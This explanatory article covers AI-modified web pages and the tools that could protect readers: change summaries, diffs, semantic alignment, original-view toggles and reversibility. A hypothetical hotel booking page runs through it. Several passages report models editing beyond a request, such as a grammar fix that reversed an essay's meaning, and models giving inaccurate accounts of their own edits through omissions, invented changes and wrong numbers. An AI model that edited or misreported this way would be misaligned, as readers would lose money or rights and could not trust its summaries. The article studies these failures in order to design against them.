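# Web pages altered by AI: change summaries, original-view toggles, provenance indicators and consent

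## How AI changes a web page between the site and the reader

An AI-modified web page is a page whose text, layout or controls a generative model has changed after the site's author made them. Tools that long predate these models also alter pages on their way to readers, but each does one narrow job. Ad blockers remove advertisements, browsers translate foreign text, and reader modes strip an article down to its words and pictures. A generative model takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "make this page simpler", and can return new wording, new styling or a page with half its contents removed. The result can differ from one run to the next, and usually nobody checks it before the reader sees it.

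A reader who books a room or follows the news on a page altered by AI may not know that it differs from what the site sent. To address this, designers can add a short summary of what the model changed, a switch back to the original, a label that names the source of the change, or a notice about which choices the software stores. How well any of these can work depends partly on what the model changed and at what point between the site and the reader it did so.

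### From server to screen

A hypothetical hotel booking page has a line on cancellation ("Free cancellation until 10 June, except for prepaid rates"), a warning ("Only 2 rooms left") and a pre-ticked box that adds £14 of travel insurance to the bill.

When a reader opens the page, the browser requests it from the hotel's server, which returns an HTML file. HTML is the markup language that sets out what a page contains, such as headings, paragraphs and tick boxes. The insurance box might be a single line of HTML, `<input type="checkbox" name="insurance" checked>`. The file also links to style sheets, which set colours, fonts, sizes and positions, and to scripts, which are small programs that run inside the page.

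Before drawing a page, the browser turns its HTML into the document object model, or DOM, a live tree of the page's elements in which the tick box is inside the booking form and the form is inside the body of the page. It then matches the style rules to the elements, works out where each one goes, and paints the result. Scripts can add, rewrite or delete elements in the tree long after the page has loaded, and the browser redraws the screen each time. The hotel's own script might do this to lower the room count from 3 to 2, and an extension can change the tree in the same way. Changing the tree doesn't change the copy on the server or any other reader's copy.

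The DOM does not record where an edit came from. If a model replaces a sentence about cancellation on a hotel's page, the browser displays the new sentence in the same place and typeface. The reader sees no sign of the change unless a designer adds one.

### Where a model can step in

AI can first change a page's text on a platform, such as a search engine, a feed or a travel site that relists a hotel's rooms. In this platform-side change, the platform runs a model over the text before sending it to the browser. Google's rewritten headlines for news articles are an example. The browser receives only the altered text, so the reader has to visit the source site, such as the hotel's own, to find the original.

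User-side changes happen in the reader's own browser, through either its built-in features or an extension, an add-on program that the reader installs. The browser is well placed to make these changes because it already holds the whole page in structured form. According to *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat*, an analysis on a company blog, when someone shares a Chrome tab with Google's Gemini model, a part of Chrome called the Page Content Agent goes through the browser's internal representation of the page. It builds a tree of every heading, link, button, image and form field, each with an identifying number and its coordinates on the screen. This process only reads the page, but editing requires the same kind of map, since a program must find a tick box before it can hide it. Google's *The new era of browsing* describes an editing feature that transforms images in the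 current browser window when the reader types a prompt in Chrome's side panel.

Extensions change a page by adding their own scripts and style rules to it. In Chrome, an extension that edits pages needs permission to read and change all data on the sites concerned. The same permission covers changing a background colour and removing a tick box.

Until recently someone had to program the extension. In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced "Describe an Extension", with which Safari generates an extension from the user's plain description. Apple's example adds a button for saving and rating recipes and doesn't rewrite any of the page. Apple released that year's system updates on 14 September, and iPhone Life's *Create Safari Extensions in Seconds* shows how to use the feature to make an extension that blocks cookies on every site the user visits. Opera followed in November with a builder in Neon,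 its experimental browser. According to AlternativeTo's *Opera now lets anyone build browser extensions by chatting with its AI* (2026), the user describes the extension in a chat, sees a preview and installs it with one click. In *Le navigateur Opera vous propose maintenant de vibe coder vos extensions*, Belfiore (2026) asked which permissions the AI gives to the extensions it builds.

In both products the model writes a program once, and the program then does the editing. A preview is useful here because the program applies the same rules on the next visit, though previewing one page does not show how those rules affect others. The other design calls a model each time the extension runs. *My chrome extensions are just prompts* (Kinlan, 2026) describes a kit that works this way, with a text file of instructions replacing the program and a second file listing the permissions. If the second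 file does not grant access to bookmarks, the model never receives the bookmark tools. Permissions therefore limit what the model can access, but they do not determine what it does with that access. Kinlan found that people who tried the kit needed a way to undo its actions because the results varied. Kinlan added an undo journal and a full trace of each run.

### What the change touches

It helps to sort changes by their effect on the page, from the least risky to the most.

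Changes of appearance affect colours, typefaces, spacing and layout but leave the words and controls in place. A reader will normally notice that a familiar site looks odd. Researchers have built an accessibility agent that edits only style sheets, so most of its mistakes affect only appearance. But a style rule can also shrink the small print or hide a paragraph, so the risk of an edit depends on its effect rather than the technique used.

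Wording changes include translation, shortening and new titles. They can give a reader a false belief, but the reworded text is on the screen, so a careful reader can question it and compare it with the confirmation email or the site's terms.

When a model hides part of a web page, the reader has little chance of noticing. If a warning is missing, the reader sees nothing to doubt, and only someone who already knew what the page should contain would look for it.

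Tick boxes, buttons and form fields are the riskiest parts of a page for AI to change, because they send the site instructions about what the reader agrees to, buys or shares. An error in one of these controls can take effect with the reader's next click, whatever the reader believes, while an error in a sentence does harm only if the reader acts on it.

Now suppose that a model has made three changes to the hotel page.

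| As the hotel sent it | As the reader sees it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| "Free cancellation until 10 June, except for prepaid rates" | "Free cancellation until 10 June" | A reader on a prepaid rate expects a refund that the hotel does not owe |
| "Only 2 rooms left" | Nothing | The reader feels less hurried, and may lose the room by waiting |
| A pre-ticked box for £14 of insurance | Nothing | The reader may buy insurance without ever seeing the offer |

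The shortened cancellation line is fluent, keeps the date, and is true for readers on a flexible rate, but the model has cut the only part that mattered to readers on a prepaid rate.

The missing warning about the last two rooms is harder to judge. Many people would be glad to lose it, because scarcity messages can be deceptive patterns, interface designs that push users into choices against their interest. But if there really are only two rooms left, the warning was useful, and a model with access only to the page cannot check.

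Whether the reader pays for the insurance depends on how the model removes the box, which the reader cannot see. If the model hides the box with a style rule, the box stays in the DOM and stays ticked. In an ordinary web form, the browser then sends the tick to the hotel along with the reader's name and dates, and the reader pays £14. If the model deletes the element instead, the browser sends nothing about insurance, and the hotel's system will probably treat that as a refusal. On a site whose scripts keep the order in memory, the insurance may stay in the basket even after deletion. The page looks the same in every case. A model instructed to remove clutter could use either method, and hiding the box, which is worse for the reader, is also about the simplest change to write.

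The ranking is a rule of thumb based on how hard an error is to notice and how directly it leads to an action. It does not account for how much money is at stake. The missing clause on prepaid rates, for example, could cost the reader the price of the whole stay.

### Who asks for it

The same edit means something different depending on who wanted it, and where the edit happens does not show who that was. A change made in the reader's browser may come from the reader, the browser's maker or the site.

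Gem Browser is the clearest recent example of a change that the reader asks for. Vidy Thatte, an engineer at Google DeepMind, showed a first version of this experimental iPhone browser on 22 July 2026. According to it-daily's *Every URL becomes a Prompt*, that version sent each address to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a fast and cheap model, which generated its own page instead of fetching and altering the real one. The model also generated sites for addresses that did not exist. Google DeepMind had shown a similar demonstration with an earlier model in March, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite generates websites almost in real time* found that the generated content soon became nonsensical.

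On 27 July Thatte announced that Gem could now open real websites and edit them with Gemini. *This AI Browser Is Building the Front End for the Dead Internet* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the result as a new visual layer over whatever site the reader visits, which can make Facebook look like a punk zine. Only this later version produces AI-modified pages in the strict sense, because it starts from a page the site's author made.

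Dellinger objects that nothing guarantees the model will change only a page's appearance, as the request seems to ask, and that it could insert invented text into a news story. Gem's page-generating mode gives this worry some support. In one XDA Developers test, reported by it-daily, the headlines of a news article survived but the model regenerated the body text. A reader would recognise the headlines and have little reason to suspect the rest. The publisher may also object even when every word survives, because someone chose how the story should look. Vargas (2026) raises the same point in *Gem Browser imagines an internet where every website is yours to redesign*.

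Gem is so far only a test release for iPhone. Users must supply their own key to Google's models, and the free allowance reportedly runs out within minutes. As of early December 2026, Thatte does not seem to have announced a substantially different version. Gem matters more as a sign of cost and speed, because rewriting a page as it loads makes sense only when a model is fast and cheap enough. Thatte's argument for Gem was that models have nearly reached that point.

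The browser's maker is a second possible source of changes to a page. Chrome's image tool needs a typed prompt and Safari's extension builder needs a description, so the reader still starts the process in both. If a maker turned on shortening or hiding by default, it would be making that choice for every reader who never opens the settings.

Platforms make the choice for their own reasons, such as fitting a title into a narrow column or getting more people to click. Publishers can also use a model on their own pages, for instance to shorten conditions that their legal staff wrote. The model does not have to run on the publisher's server. WebAI, which Opera released as a preview in October 2026, lets websites and extensions call a model on the reader's own computer. *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the reader controls access through a separate permission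 for each site. The hotel could use such a system to reword its page on the reader's machine, so the edit would happen on the user's side but serve the hotel's purpose.

On the booking page, the source of each change affects how far to trust it. The reader might well have asked for the scarcity warning to be removed. The shorter cancellation line could be an honest mistake by the reader's own extension, but it would be more suspicious if it came from a travel site that earns commission on each booking. Hiding the insurance box while leaving it ticked benefits whoever sells the insurance.

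### Silent and marked changes

A change is marked if something on the page shows that it was made, whether or not the change is described, and silent if nothing does.

Website Modifier is a browser extension that uses OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, to rewrite the text of any page. Its maker's Chrome Web Store listing gives the example of changing an unemployment rate from 3.7% to 5.2% and leaving everything else alone. The author's name and publication date stay in place, so the false figure appears under the byline of a journalist who never wrote it. The free version puts a watermark over the altered page, and a one-time $5 licence removes the watermark. The maker offers the tool for design mock-ups and media-literacy lessons, and states that it is not for deception. The extension has only 4 users, according to its listing, but it shows how little work it takes to alter a page without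 marking the change.

Someone who has just typed that instruction knows the figure is false, whether or not the page marks it. That knowledge fades, and the next person to use the computer doesn't have it. Website Modifier can save an alteration and reapply it whenever the browser returns to the same address. Approval in advance has a similar weakness. With *browse*, a Chrome Web Store extension that had 14 users in November 2026, a reader asks a coding agent to change how a site looks or works, approves the resulting script, and can turn it off at any time. These controls protect the reader at first, but three months later the script may still be running on a page that the hotel has since redesigned, and the reader may have forgotten it.

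Someone looking at the altered hotel page could fairly ask four things.

1. What changed? A watermark reveals only that something did. The reader needs to learn that the exception for prepaid rates has gone, and preferably before paying.
2. Can I get the original back? After a user-side change the browser can usually fetch the hotel's page again and show it without the edits. After a platform-side change the reader depends on the platform or on a link to the source.
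3. Who made the change? The answer might be the reader's own extension, the browser, a travel site or the hotel, and each has different reasons for making it.
4. Is my choice recorded? If the reader restores the room warning or switches the extension off, the software may forget it at once, keep it on the device or send it to a company. Kinlan's kit keeps its undo journal in the browser's own storage, a fact that a reader could learn from the documentation but not from the altered page.

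## Change summaries: telling the reader what was altered

A change summary is a short account for the reader of what a tool altered on a page and why. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have written similar summaries for years. When they save a change, they can add a comment on what it does and why, and moderators see that comment first when deciding whether to accept the edit. Šakota, Johnson and colleagues (2024) found in *Edisum* that the comment is missing or incomplete for many edits.

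A label gives the reader less information than a summary does. "Edited by AI" would be true of the hotel page whether the edit changed its typeface or removed its exception for prepaid rates, so a reader can't tell from the label whether to worry. An explanation of motive, such as "Simplified for easier reading", gives the purpose of the edit but not what changed, and it could be true even of the shortened cancellation line.

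The reason for a change is also harder to check than the change itself. A reader who compares the two cancellation lines can see that four words are gone, but not why. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, distinguishes the edit action (insert, delete, merge, split) from the edit intention, which is the editor's goal. Most of the datasets it reviews rely on people to label the intentions. A page tool can safely state one reason, the instruction the reader gave it. It can say "You asked to hide urgency messages" because that request is stored, but it would be guessing if it said "This message was misleading."

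### From a count to an animation

The shortest summary is a count, such as "3 changes on this page". It takes up little space and gives the reader a reason to look further, but it counts a change to a tick box for a £14 charge the same as a change to a comma.

Inline marks show each change in its place, striking through what the model deleted and highlighting what it added, as word processors do. A mark needs something to attach to, so a tool that removes a whole warning has to leave a stub behind ("1 message hidden here"), or the largest changes will go unmarked. Red and green marks don't help blind readers who use screen readers, so the tool also has to describe each change in words.

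A side-by-side view shows both versions in full and leaves readers to find the differences, which people are not very good at. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, showed 50 people two groups of ten short texts written by a language model and asked what differed between the groups. In one task, the texts described a Dr Li or a Dr Smith, and fewer than 60% of participants found the planted difference, which was the doctor's gender. In the other, the texts described harvests in Kansas and Kenya, and only 25% noticed that the crops differed, while 54% reported differences that were only random variation. Participants did better, especially on the crops, when the screen also showed words picked out by Spotlight, a program designed to find words that are more frequent in one group.

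Those participants knew that there might be a difference and could see both groups, which is more than the reader of a silently altered page has. But they had to find a pattern across twenty texts that varied at random, which is harder than comparing two versions of one cancellation line. The study is most relevant to someone who wants to know what an extension habitually does, such as whether it tends to drop exceptions. A reader is unlikely to work that out from a few visits without a program to do the counting.

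A sentence in plain language is the quickest way to explain what a change means, and it can state a consequence ("prepaid bookings do not get free cancellation"). It can also be false, because a model writes it.

An animated transition shows the old version turning into the new one. Wu and Masson (2026), in *AInimation*, tested transitions in which deleted characters fade out on red and added ones fade in on green. Sixteen people aged 18 to 26 viewed text and images that a model had altered, both with the animation and with the new version appearing at once and staying on screen for the same total time. They then estimated how many words or elements the model had removed and how many it had added. The error was the sum of how far the two estimates were from the true numbers. The animation reduced this error by 3.17 on average (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 4.28). The reduction was largest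 for text whose grammar the model had corrected, where the average error fell from 7.75 to 1.88.

The version that appeared at once had no marks, so the benefit may have come more from the colours than from the movement, and static marks might work as well. Participants also only counted changes. A reader could correctly count four deleted words on the hotel page without realising that those words were the exception. An animation also ends within a few seconds, so it needs a replay button or a lasting record beside it.

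### How a diff works

Most of these forms depend on a diff, a computed list of what a tool added, removed or replaced between two versions. The classical method finds the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both versions in the same order, even if other words come in between. It then marks the remaining words in the original as deleted and the remaining words in the new version as inserted.

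To find the series, the program fills in a grid. The cell L(i, j) holds the length of the longest match between the first i words of the original and the first j words of the new version, and is zero when either is empty. If word i and word j are the same, then L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1. If they differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). The last cell holds the length for the whole sentence, and tracing back from it shows which words matched.

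The hotel's cancellation line has nine words and the model's version has five.

| Original | Free | cancellation | until | 10 | June | except | for | prepaid | rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Free | cancellation | until | 10 | June | – | – | – | – |
| Longest match so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The longest match is five words, so the diff contains 9 − 5 = 4 deletions and 5 − 5 = 0 insertions. The four deleted words are the whole of the exception. (Even here the details matter. A program that splits text only at spaces treats "June," with its comma and "June" without it as different words, and reports five deletions and one insertion. A sensible tool separates the punctuation first.)

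This diff is exact, quick to compute and easy to read because the model only cut words. If the model had instead written "You can cancel free of charge until 10 June", a program that ignores capital letters would find only "free", "until", "10" and "June" in both sentences. The diff would mark five words as deleted and five as inserted, and four of those ten matter. Moved text causes a similar problem. The method keeps words in order, so a paragraph that the model only moved down the page appears as one deletion and one insertion.

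A complete diff of a web page, unlike one of a plain document, has to compare what the reader can see and what the forms would send, as well as the code. If a style rule hides a ticked insurance box, comparing the HTML finds nothing missing, and comparing the text on the screen doesn't show that the form will still send the tick. One new style rule can also hide twenty elements at once.

### Grouping edits by meaning

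Semantic alignment matches passages by meaning instead of exact wording. Lan and colleagues describe the usual steps. A program first divides both versions into sentences or paragraphs. It then pairs each unit with its counterpart, often by using a language model to convert each unit into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finding the closest match. Finally, it compares the paired units, which recent methods also do by meaning.

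On the reworded cancellation line, such a program would match "Free cancellation" with "You can cancel free of charge", find "until 10 June" unchanged, and find no match for "Except for prepaid rates". Instead of ten marked words, the reader would see one rewording and one deletion, and could ignore all but the deletion.

The next step is to sort the edits into those that keep the meaning and those that change it. In a simplified scheme, Lan and colleagues put corrections of spelling, grammar and formatting in the first group, and simplification, added information and corrected facts in the second. Treating simplification as a change of meaning seems right for the hotel page, where a request to "make this simpler" could cost the reader a refund.

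The amount of text changed is a poor guide to how much the change matters. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which changing 200 g of butter to 800 g alters one character and ruins the dish, while changing it to 0.2 kg alters more characters and makes no difference. To score such edits properly, the researchers wrote a separate program for each of 52 kinds of document. The recipe program extracts and compares ingredients, quantities, units and steps. They also tried general measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, but these captured at most 25% of the variation in the programs' scores.

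A page tool should probably divide the work the same way. Ordinary code can extract every price, date, quantity, link and tick box from both versions and compare them exactly. The tool then needs semantic alignment only for the prose, where a grouping mistake is less likely to hide a changed number.

### How far models stray from the request

An easy way to write a summary would be to repeat the reader's instruction in the past tense, turning "fix the grammar" into "Fixed the grammar". That summary is accurate only if the model did what it was asked and nothing else.

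Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested this on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft and revised it after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and measured how far each revision moved the essay's meaning, again by turning the texts into numbers. The students' revisions made small shifts in many directions, while the models' general revisions made larger shifts, mostly in one direction.

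The paper reports that meaning shifted even under requests for minimal edits or grammar corrections. These two results deserve different weight, because the prompt for "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which few people would call a light edit. The grammar prompt was limited to grammar and produced much smaller shifts. With the expert's comments attached, the shift was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Without them, it was 0.012 and 0.013. The comments often concerned content, so attaching them could lead a model to change more than grammar.

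Even when the average change is small, individual changes can be serious. In one example the researchers picked out, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, returned "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It also dropped the "perhaps". A summary reading "Corrected grammar" would have been false and could have left the student unaware that the meaning had changed.

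The recipe example comes from a larger experiment, in which Laban and colleagues gave 19 models real documents to edit. Each task came with its reverse, such as splitting an accounts ledger by category and then merging it back in date order, so a perfect model would end with the original document. After 20 steps, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, had degraded about 25% of the content on average. A web page normally goes through one edit per visit, so the scores after the first pair of steps are a fairer comparison, and these were between 94% and 97% for the same three models. Newer models may do better. The errors were few but severe, so a reader who checked only a paragraph or two would probably have missed them.

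The closest evidence from real web pages comes from a Chrome extension for blind and low-vision shoppers, described in *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (Yu, Ryskeldiev and colleagues, 2025). The extension used GPT-4o, now an old model, to rewrite pages from shops such as Amazon so that headings and sections came in a sensible order. Screen-reader users found the rewritten pages easier to navigate, but on long pages such as Amazon's search results, the model sometimes dropped product links. The researchers added code that compared the new page with the original, restored missing links, and showed the result only if the two were more than 90% similar. One or two broken links still got through on some pages.

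The repair worked because links are easy to list and compare. The similarity threshold offers much less protection. If the hotel page has 600 words, losing the four-word exception changes less than 1% of them, so the page would pass even if the threshold were far above 90%. The extension had a second mode in which the model could change only the HTML tags. This lowered the risk of losing content, but the model could no longer move product details above the reviews.

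### When the model describes its own edit

The simplest way to get a change summary is to ask the model that edited the page what it changed. But the model keeps no list of its edits as it works, so the summary is a second piece of generated text that can contain its own errors. It may reflect what the model was asked to do more closely than what it did. The summary is also not an independent check, because a model that took an exception for clutter when editing a line may well do so again when deciding what to mention.

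On the hotel page the errors might look like this.

| Error | The summary reads | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Hid an urgency message" | It also cut the exception and hid the insurance box |
| Invented change | "Removed two advertisements" | The page had no advertisements |
| Misdescription | "Removed repetition from the cancellation terms" | It cut an exception that appeared nowhere else |
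| Wrong number | "Hid a £4 insurance option" | The insurance costs £14 |

*EdiTikZ* (Greisinger, Zhao and Eger, 2026) counted such errors in descriptions of edits to scientific figures. A model received two versions of a figure, with the drawing code for both, and wrote instructions for turning one into the other. Annotators checked a sample of 125 pairs and found at least one error in half of the descriptions. 34% omitted a change, 33% misread a number, position or other attribute, and 10% invented something. Yet the annotators rated 83% of the descriptions good or very good, so a description can read well and still omit a change. Without the code, the share with an error rose to 80%, and the share with a misread number rose from 1% to 8.5%. The model was describing differences between figures that people had made, so the study measures how well models describe edits in general, not how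 honestly they report their own.

Programmers have more experience with models reporting their own work, because a coding agent that proposes a change to a project also writes the description that human reviewers read. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) raises the concern that agents write these descriptions without human oversight and could mislead reviewers on a large scale. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more reassuring. On one measure of how closely the description matches the code in meaning, agents averaged 0.94 and human programmers 0.93. But a description that left out one change in ten would also score highly on a measure like that, even if the missing change was the important one.

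A safer design uses the model only to word the summary. The extension records each edit as it makes it, including the element, the old content and the new content. This is more reliable than comparing two snapshots of a live page, because the hotel's own scripts may change the page between snapshots, and the summary would then attribute those changes to the AI. The model receives one recorded edit at a time and writes a sentence about it. Ordinary code can check that every edit has a sentence, that every sentence belongs to an edit, and that any price or date in a sentence also appears in the record of that edit.

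Those checks catch most omissions, inventions and wrong numbers, as long as the record is complete. They do not catch a misdescription such as "removed repetition", though a second model could look for one. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark for comparing programmers' descriptions with their code, uses a prompt to check, among other things, whether the description omits an important change or contains anything misleading. The second model can also be wrong, so the best protection is to print the deleted words next to the sentence describing the change and let the reader judge.

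There is some evidence that models write good change summaries when they start from a computed list of changes. Šakota and colleagues gave models a representation of the diff for each Wikipedia edit, and the commercial models wrote better summaries than human editors had. Greisinger and colleagues' result with and without the drawing code also supports this.

### Approving edits one by one

A tool can also show its changes for approval before making them. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) describe InkSync, a text editor they built on GPT-4. InkSync shows each suggested edit inside the document, with deleted and inserted words in different colours, and the writer accepts or dismisses it. The model has to supply the exact text to be replaced, and InkSync discards the suggestion if that text isn't in the draft.

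In the first of two studies, 52 people customised emails for a fictional travel agency, each using three of six versions of the InkSync editor. The finished emails contained an average of 5.2 typos and informal phrases with all of InkSync's suggestion tools, 12.8 with an ordinary chat window and 12.9 with no AI help. Of 200 documents from the study, 28% had minor factual errors and 12% had major ones. Four of the six versions asked people to approve each edit, but a person can approve a sentence that reads well without knowing whether it is true.

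Laban and colleagues then added a warning to any edit that introduced new information, with suggested web searches for checking it. With this checking, people in the second study accepted 44% fewer inaccurate edits. Someone who later audited all the model's text still in the document could find up to 73% of the inaccurate edits.

The warning would not have flagged the shortened cancellation line on the hotel page, because the line leaves information out without adding any. A page tool needs the opposite warning, for edits that remove a condition, a price or a choice.

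Readers also differ from writers, who know the draft and expect to spend time on it. Somebody booking a room has not seen the original and will not approve forty edits before reading the page. InkSync has an "Accept All" button for suggestions that come through its chat, and a hurried reader would press it. Asking first makes sense for the few edits that affect a tick box, a price or the terms of a sale, but a summary afterwards is enough for the rest.

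*NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent tool for programmers that offers a way to keep such a summary short. The programmer can set the summary to an overview, a procedure or a line-by-line account, and pointing at a phrase highlights the matching code. After an edit, the tool marks only the parts of the summary that changed. The researchers chose this because a summary written afresh each time mixes real changes with accidental rewording, and the programmer can't tell them apart. Twenty developers who tried NaturalEdit reported better understanding and a stronger sense of control. These are self-reports, and InkSync's first study showed that a sense of control is not the same as catching errors.

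### A summary for the hotel page

A change summary can fail by giving too much detail as well as too little. Hedderich and colleagues cut their texts to 30 words after a pilot study suggested that more would overwhelm people, and several of Wu and Masson's participants found the animations most useful when few things moved. A model that restyles a page may make hundreds of edits, and a reader who has to scroll past 200 colour changes is unlikely to reach the change to the insurance box.

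The ranking of edits by risk gives an order. Changes to tick boxes, prices and forms come first, followed by hidden content and by wording that alters the meaning. Appearance and harmless rewording can share one line that opens into a full list for anyone who wants it. For the three changes to the hotel page, supposing that the model hid the insurance box with a style rule, a good summary might read:

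> **Your extension made 3 changes to this page.**
>
> **Insurance:** it hid a box that is still ticked. Unless you untick it, you will pay £14 for travel insurance. *Show the box*
>
> **Cancellation:** it cut the words "except for prepaid rates". If your rate is prepaid, cancellation is not free. *Show the full line*
>
> **Message:** it hid "Only 2 rooms left", because you asked to hide urgency messages. *Show the message*

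This summary is about 70 words, short enough to read before paying. It identifies the source of the changes and quotes the hotel's own words where they matter. The only reason included for the changes is the reader's request, and there is no claim about whether two rooms are actually left. The cancellation line explains the consequence in plain language. A model is most useful for this kind of explanation but could also get it wrong, so the deleted words appear beside it. The line about insurance should also appear next to the payment button, because by then the reader may have forgotten a notice at the top of the page.

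If the model had deleted the box rather than hiding it, the first item would have to be different. The extension can tell which happened by checking what the form is about to send. An extension that can detect a hidden but ticked box could also leave the box on the page, which would serve the reader better than a warning.

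## Original-view toggles: getting the unaltered page back

A reader who learns from a summary that a tool has cut the exception for prepaid rates will probably want to see the hotel's own page. An original-view toggle switches between the altered page and the page as the site sent it. Restoring the original words is usually easy, but it is harder to do so without breaking the page or losing what the reader has typed.

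### What it means to revert an edit

An edit is fully reversible if the page meets three conditions after the reader reverts it:

1. It looks as the site sent it.
2. It behaves as it would have if no tool had touched it, so its buttons, forms and scripts all work.
3. It keeps what the reader has typed, ticked or chosen in the meantime.

If a page keeps updating after it loads, an original-view toggle should show how it would look now without the tool's edits, rather than how it looked when it arrived. Suppose a tool hides the message "Only 2 rooms left", and ten minutes later the hotel's script lowers the number to 1. A toggle that restored the original message would show an outdated number.

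Keeping the reader's input can also conflict with restoring the page's look. If the reader unticks the insurance box and later asks for the original page, a toggle that copies the hotel's page exactly would tick the box again and add £14 to the bill. The toggle should leave the box unticked, because the hotel only suggested the insurance and the reader declined it.

### Four ways to build the switch

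A tool can change a page's appearance by adding a style sheet on top of the site's own. Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026), in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, used this method in a Chrome extension meant to make pages more accessible. The added sheet doesn't alter the site's rules, so removing it restores the original look in one step. Anything the reader has typed stays in place because the tool never replaced the text boxes.

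A style sheet is little use for changing words, though. MacRumors' *iOS 27* lists some of the prompts Apple suggests for having Safari build an extension. One, setting a minimum font size of 14 points, needs only a style rule, but another, putting the page into pirate speech, means replacing the text.

To undo a replacement, the tool can store the original of each element it changes and put it back on request. But the site's own scripts often keep references to particular pieces of the page, and they can malfunction when those pieces are replaced. Suga's *Google Translate compatibility* (2025), a software company's note on a bug fix, describes this problem with Google Translate, which removes each piece of text and inserts a new element with the translation. React, a widely used library for building web pages, keeps its reference to the old piece. When React updates a status message, it changes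 text that is no longer on the page, and the reader still sees the old translation. When it tries to remove a piece that Translate has already removed, it produces an error and the page can crash.

These faults appear while the translation is on the screen, before anyone asks for the original, but they also affect what a toggle should store. Putting back the piece of text that React is updating shows the current message, while putting back a copy of the words shows the message as it was when the translation began. If a tool saves the insurance box as a line of HTML and later builds a new box from it, the new box will look right. But a script that the hotel attached to the old box may not respond to the new one, so unticking it could leave the £14 in the basket.

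A log of inverse edits records, for each change, the change that would undo it. If the tool deleted four words from the end of the cancellation line, the log holds an instruction to put them back there. To restore the whole page, the tool undoes the edits from latest to earliest, because a later edit may depend on an earlier one. The log takes up little space and can let the reader undo one edit while keeping the rest, as long as no later edit changed the same text. However, an instruction may fail if something other than the tool has changed the page since the edit. If the hotel's script has rebuilt the booking form, for example, the tool may find nothing to change, or insert the words in the wrong place.

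Reloading the page discards everything on it and fetches a fresh copy from the server. The reader gets the site's real page with working scripts, which the stored copy and the log can't guarantee. Firefox restores translated pages this way. Hentzschel, in *Consider reverting the translation without reloading the page*, asked Mozilla, Firefox's maker, for an alternative. Mozilla's engineers considered storing the original pieces of the page, but saw a risk that elements on a changing page would be restored incorrectly and cause faults. They chose the reload as simpler and safer, but accepted that readers could lose information.

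One commenter on the request fills in Swedish government forms and often has to switch between the translation and the original, because Swedish has several words for "incorporation" and the form requires the right one. Reloading the page to see the original can lose what someone has already entered in a form. A Firefox user called grixa, in *firefox-translations "show original" button*, also complained of lost data, and another user pointed out that reloading a chatroom may bring up only newer messages, leaving the reader unable to check the original of an earlier one. Mozilla later raised the priority of Hentzschel's request, but it was still open in March 2026.

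| Method | What it restores well | What it can fail to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an added style sheet | Colours, sizes, layout and hidden elements | Words or elements that a tool changed by other means |
| Put back stored originals | Wording and deleted elements | Links to the site's scripts, and updates made since the edit |
| Run inverse edits | Single edits as well as the whole page | Edits to parts of the page that the site has since rebuilt |
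| Reload | The site's current page, in working order | Unsent form entries and content that the site no longer shows |

A careful tool would combine these methods, for example by changing the page's appearance with a style sheet, keeping the original pieces of text so it can restore the wording, and leaving form controls where they are. It would then need to reload the page only if the site had rebuilt it, and could first warn the reader about unsent form entries. An extension that edits pages automatically must switch itself off before the reload, or it will alter the fresh copy too.

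### The box that is hidden but still ticked

If a tool hides the insurance box with a style rule, the box stays ticked, so a £120 room still costs £134.

In HTML, form controls in a hidden part of a page still send their contents. WHATWG's *User interaction*, a chapter of the standard that browser makers follow, says that when an attribute hides the controls, "only their presentation to the user changes." Browsers do the same when a style rule hides them. In W3C's *Is Safari right or wrong?*, a 2005 discussion on a web-standards mailing list, one participant explained why they should. If hiding a control stopped it from being sent, a style sheet would control what a page does as well as how it looks, and a reader who switched styles could change an order without knowing it.

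If the reader presses "Show original" before paying, the tool removes its style rule and the box reappears, still ticked. The reader can untick it, go back to the simplified page and pay £120. The edit meets all three conditions for reversibility, since the original look returns, the form works and the reader's choice is kept. But reversibility only helps readers who ask for the original. A reader who never presses the button pays £134, and has no reason to press it because the simplified page looks complete.

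The tool could untick the box when it hides it, so that the order matches the screen. But that would decline an offer on the reader's behalf and leave the toggle with no good way to show the original. Restoring the tick would add £14 to the bill just because the reader looked at the hotel's page, while leaving the box unticked would show a page that isn't quite what the hotel sent. Leaving it unticked is better, with a note that the extension removed the tick.

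In both cases, switching views may change what the reader sees but must never change what the form will send. An extension can test this by comparing the form's contents before and after each switch. The test wouldn't catch the original mistake of hiding a ticked box, so the tool also has to check that the altered view shows every charge in the order.

### What no toggle can undo

Once the reader presses "Pay", the order is on the hotel's server and nothing in the browser can undo it. The reader has to ask for a refund under the hotel's terms. If the rate was prepaid, the exception that the tool cut from those terms applies, and the toggle would reveal it too late to affect the reader's decision to book.

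A toggle also can't undo sending a form. It can restore a privacy notice that a tool removed, but it can't take back the phone number that the reader gave without seeing the notice. Some sites save entries as people type, so they may have received the number before the reader pressed anything.

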